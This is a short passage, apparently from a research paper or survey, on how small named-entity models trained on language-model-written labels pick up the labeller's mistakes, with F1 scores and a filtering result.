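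Loss does little better once the model has fitted the errors, as Li and colleagues found with text classifiers. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that small models trained to find names in text also picked up mistakes from machine-written labels. On one collection of mixed texts, a model trained on labels written by a language model had an F1 score of 65.5%, close to the language model's own 66.2%. Training on correct labels gave 82.0%.

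The kind of mistake the language model made depended on the prompt. On a set of Wikipedia texts, one prompt led it to mark many ordinary words as names, and these false names made up 64% of its errors. Leaving out only the suspect labels of that kind during training raised the small model's F1 score from 60.2% to 64.8%.
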